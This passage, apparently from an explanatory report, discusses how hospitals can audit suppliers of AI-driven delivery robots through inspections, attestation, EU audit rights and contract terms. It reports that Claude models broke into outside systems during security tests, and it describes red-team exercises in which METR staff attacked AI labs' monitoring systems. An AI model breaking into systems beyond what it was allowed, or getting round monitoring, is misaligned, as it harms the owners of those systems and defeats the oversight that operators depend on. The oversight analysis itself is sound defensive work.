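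The reason behind a verdict matters when the system is about to change. A faster robot may still be acceptable if the hospital's current robots rarely hurt anyone because the supplier's monitoring works well, but it may not be if injuries are rare because the robots are slow.

METR had much wider access for a second pair of studies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report on how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher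 figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

Preparing for an inspection can also turn up problems before the inspector has read anything. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

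Inspectors can learn more by trying to defeat the safeguards. METR's *Updates* page describes two such exercises in 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. A later three-week exercise, with a colleague from Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A hospital could ask for a similar test, in which an inspector sits in the supplier's office and tries to edit the robots' instructions without setting off an alarm.

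Public information is sometimes reliable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In the two reviews of Anthropic's risk report, private evidence changed the reasons and the margins but not the overall verdict of low risk. All of these findings come from one evaluator, at companies that had agreed to give it access. A supplier with something to hide would presumably refuse, so access could change the findings more at companies that don't allow it.

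In its June progress report, METR (2026) considers repeated assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than the current standard of assessing one model at its public release. The hospital has the same reason to prefer regular inspections of its supplier to a single inspection of one robot.

### Attestation

An inspector who has examined the right files still doesn't know whether the robots and servers are running them. Attestation can help to establish this. For a server that runs the remote model, it works as follows:

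1. The inspector examines one version of the software, including the model file, and works out the hash value that a security chip should hold after the server loads it.
2. When the server starts, each program calculates the hash of the next one before running it, and passes the result to the chip.
3. The chip combines each result with the value it already holds. Other programs can add to this value but cannot set it to whatever they like, so a program that has loaded cannot erase the evidence.
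4. The hospital sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs the number and its current value together, with a secret key that should never leave the chip.
6. The hospital checks the signature against a certificate from the chip maker, then compares the value with the inspector's.

Step 3 builds the same kind of hash chain as a tamper-evident log. Any change to a program alters the final value, and the robots can then refuse to connect. The random number stops the supplier from replaying a signed statement made when the server was running the audited version.

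The chip measures what the server loads at startup. If the software later fetches the model's instructions from a database, the measurement is the same whether those instructions forbid robots from entering bay 4 or encourage them to. Designers can close this gap by having the audited software include a hash of the current instructions in every signed reply. The measurement may also stay the same if an intruder exploits a bug in a running program.

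Attestation gives only partial evidence of how data is used. If the inspector has confirmed that the audited program deletes each camera image, a matching attestation value is good evidence that this program deletes its copy. That evidence doesn't cover copies on another machine that handled the image earlier, or on a storage server that received it for "quality checks".

The hospital also has to trust the chip maker. A government could force the company to sign a false statement about what software the server ran, and a thief with the right key could forge one. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted such keys from Intel processors.

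Audits can also be too slow. If an inspector needs three weeks to examine a firmware version and the supplier releases a new one every two weeks, the fleet will be running a newer version before the inspector finishes. Examining only the changes between versions would be faster, provided the supplier hands over a complete list of them. Even if the software on the server exactly matches the audited version, that version may be unsafe.

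### Audit rights that already exist

Public authorities in the European Union have the strongest rights on paper. Article 74 of the AI Act entitles market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product safety, to full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its provider used for training, validation and testing. This access can be remote where appropriate. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. A 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets them inspect premises unannounced, buy products under a false identity and take those products apart.

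Article 74 probably won't apply directly to the delivery robots, because the July 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The 2019 regulation still applies, and the Machinery Regulation lets authorities request source code or programming logic from the technical documentation when they need it to check safety requirements. It is less clear whether they will be able to demand a remote model's training data. The hospital gets none of these powers, though it can complain to the authority.

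A German authority cannot inspect a data centre in Texas or Shenzhen in person. It can demand documents from the supplier's EU representative and ask for a remote connection to the server, but without attestation it has little assurance that the machine it connects to is the one serving the robots. It can also restrict sales or order a recall. That threat is credible after several injuries, but much less so when a supplier has merely been slow to produce its update records, because hospitals would lose robots they rely on.

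An auditor whom the company invites can go where a foreign authority can't. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has now agreed to do the following by 31 December 2026:

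- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls

Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, Stan notes. The accord also has yet to fully define the "critical areas" that the internal controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

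Google's auditor could in principle check, inside Google's data centre, which model answers a robot in a European hospital. The published deadlines do not require this check or entitle customers to its results. Of the robot suppliers mentioned so far, only Google, which develops robot models, has signed the accord. No Chinese model provider has signed it.

### Contract terms for a hospital

The hospital can fill some of these gaps in its purchase contract. In plain words, the terms might read:

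- Notice: "The supplier will tell us at least 14 days before it changes the firmware, the remote model, the model's instructions or the company that runs the model. It may install an urgent security fix sooner if it tells us the same day."
- Pinned versions: "The supplier will keep the versions we have accepted in service until we accept new ones, for up to 90 days. If a model provider shuts a model down earlier, the robots will switch to a simpler mode that doesn't need it."
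- Logs: "We may read the logs of our own robots at any time. After an injury, the supplier will preserve every related record and give us a copy within 24 hours."
- Unannounced tests: "We or our auditor may send test requests by the same route as real ones, without saying which they are. Our auditor may also visit the supplier's offices and control rooms during working hours without warning."
- Suspension and rollback: "We may stop the robots, refuse an update or ask for the previous version, without penalty. The supplier will keep that version ready for 60 days and tell us about any security flaws in it."
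- Other companies: "The supplier will get matching rights from its model provider and contractors, or list in writing the ones it could not get."

The simpler mode is necessary because a supplier cannot promise the hospital more notice than its own provider gives. When Google shut down Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 with 16 days' notice, a supplier that owed the hospital 14 days' notice would have had two days to choose and test a replacement before notifying the hospital. In the simpler mode, nurses could pick a destination from a list on the robot's screen.

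The last term will be the hardest to negotiate. A large model provider has little reason to let a robot company's customers into its data centres, and the EU's amendment leaves out the AI Act's rule that would have made component suppliers cooperate. Even a refusal is useful if the supplier must list it before the sale, because the hospital then knows which claims it cannot check. Hospitals that buy together have a better chance of getting the other terms.

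### Secrecy, security, cost and independence

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information out of a published audit. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. The hospital's audit could follow this model well. The supplier could redact its route-planning method, but the auditor could still tell readers that the redacted pages contained the reason for failing the robot.

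An auditor's access also gives intruders another way in. In August 2026, METR disclosed that earlier that year attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A firm with live access to 500 hospital robots' cameras would be a far more attractive target, so the auditor should be able to read records but not command robots. Examining the most sensitive files on the supplier's premises would avoid making another copy.

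Suppose a full inspection takes two people three weeks, at a hypothetical $5,000 per person per week. Each inspection would cost $30,000, so inspecting all 26 firmware versions released in a year would cost $780,000, or $1,560 per robot in a fleet of 500. Four inspections a year would cost $240 per robot, and automated tests could cover the versions in between. A hospital with only 20 robots would pay $6,000 per robot for the same four inspections. Sharing one auditor among the supplier's customers is much cheaper because the auditor can examine the common software once for all of them.

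If the supplier chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Cruise hired the law firm that investigated it, and the companies in the White House accord will hire their own auditors too. An auditor may also soften findings in advance if they know the supplier can veto the report or redact any part of it. Anthropic had that right over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did not use it, and the right did no visible harm.

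Closer access can make inspectors dependent on the company they inspect. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced it had begun to give six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. The company cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, which is an improvement, but people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions. To reduce this risk for the robot fleet, the hospitals could appoint the auditor for a fixed term, pay it from a fund the supplier contributes to, and change the individual inspectors every few years.

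### Arrangements that need less access

The hospital can also reduce the number of things that somebody has to inspect.

| Arrangement | What it removes | What still needs checking | Security patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots work offline | The remote model, telemetry and changes from a distance | Firmware, and attacks from nearby | None until somebody installs them by hand |
| Robots use an isolated network | Connections to addresses the hospital hasn't approved | What the approved servers do with the data | Available through an approved server |
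| Firmware stays at one version | Behaviour changes caused by new firmware | The remote model and its instructions | Lost, unless the supplier releases them separately |
| The model runs on the hospital's own server | Unannounced changes to the model and its instructions | Firmware, and the hospital's own staff | The hospital has to patch the server |

Running a robot offline removes most of the need to inspect servers abroad, and it is practical for some jobs when the control policy is small enough to run on the robot. But the supplier can then no longer compare failures across the fleet or provide a remote operator. Being offline also doesn't make the robot secure. Someone within Bluetooth range could have used the UniPwn flaw to take over a Unitree G1 whether or not it had an internet connection.

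A milder measure is to put the robots on an isolated network, where the hospital's firewall lets each one reach only a short list of addresses. This blocks undisclosed telemetry to other servers and can keep an infected robot away from patients' records. But if the supplier uses one address for both route requests and stored images, the firewall cannot distinguish them, because the traffic is encrypted.

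Keeping a fleet on one firmware version keeps old tests useful and lets the fleet build up a long record with that version, but it also leaves known flaws unpatched. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on separate security updates should reduce this conflict from December 2027. Until then, a hospital that refuses a new navigation policy may also miss the fix for a flaw that lets strangers steer the robot.

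Running an openly available model on the hospital's own server gives the hospital the most control. Its staff hold the model file, write or approve the instructions, and can keep both unchanged for as long as they like. The hospital also needs suitable hardware and people to maintain it, which a large hospital group can afford more easily than a care home. If the robot's firmware accepts only the supplier's server, the hospital has to negotiate the right to use its own before buying the robot.

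For the delivery fleet, an isolated network and a short delay on updates are probably the best starting point. Updates go to a server in the hospital, staff test them for three days, and the robots install those that pass. If attackers are already using the flaw that an update fixes, three days is too long, so the hospital should install the update at once and keep the robots at walking pace and away from patients' bays until the tests are done.
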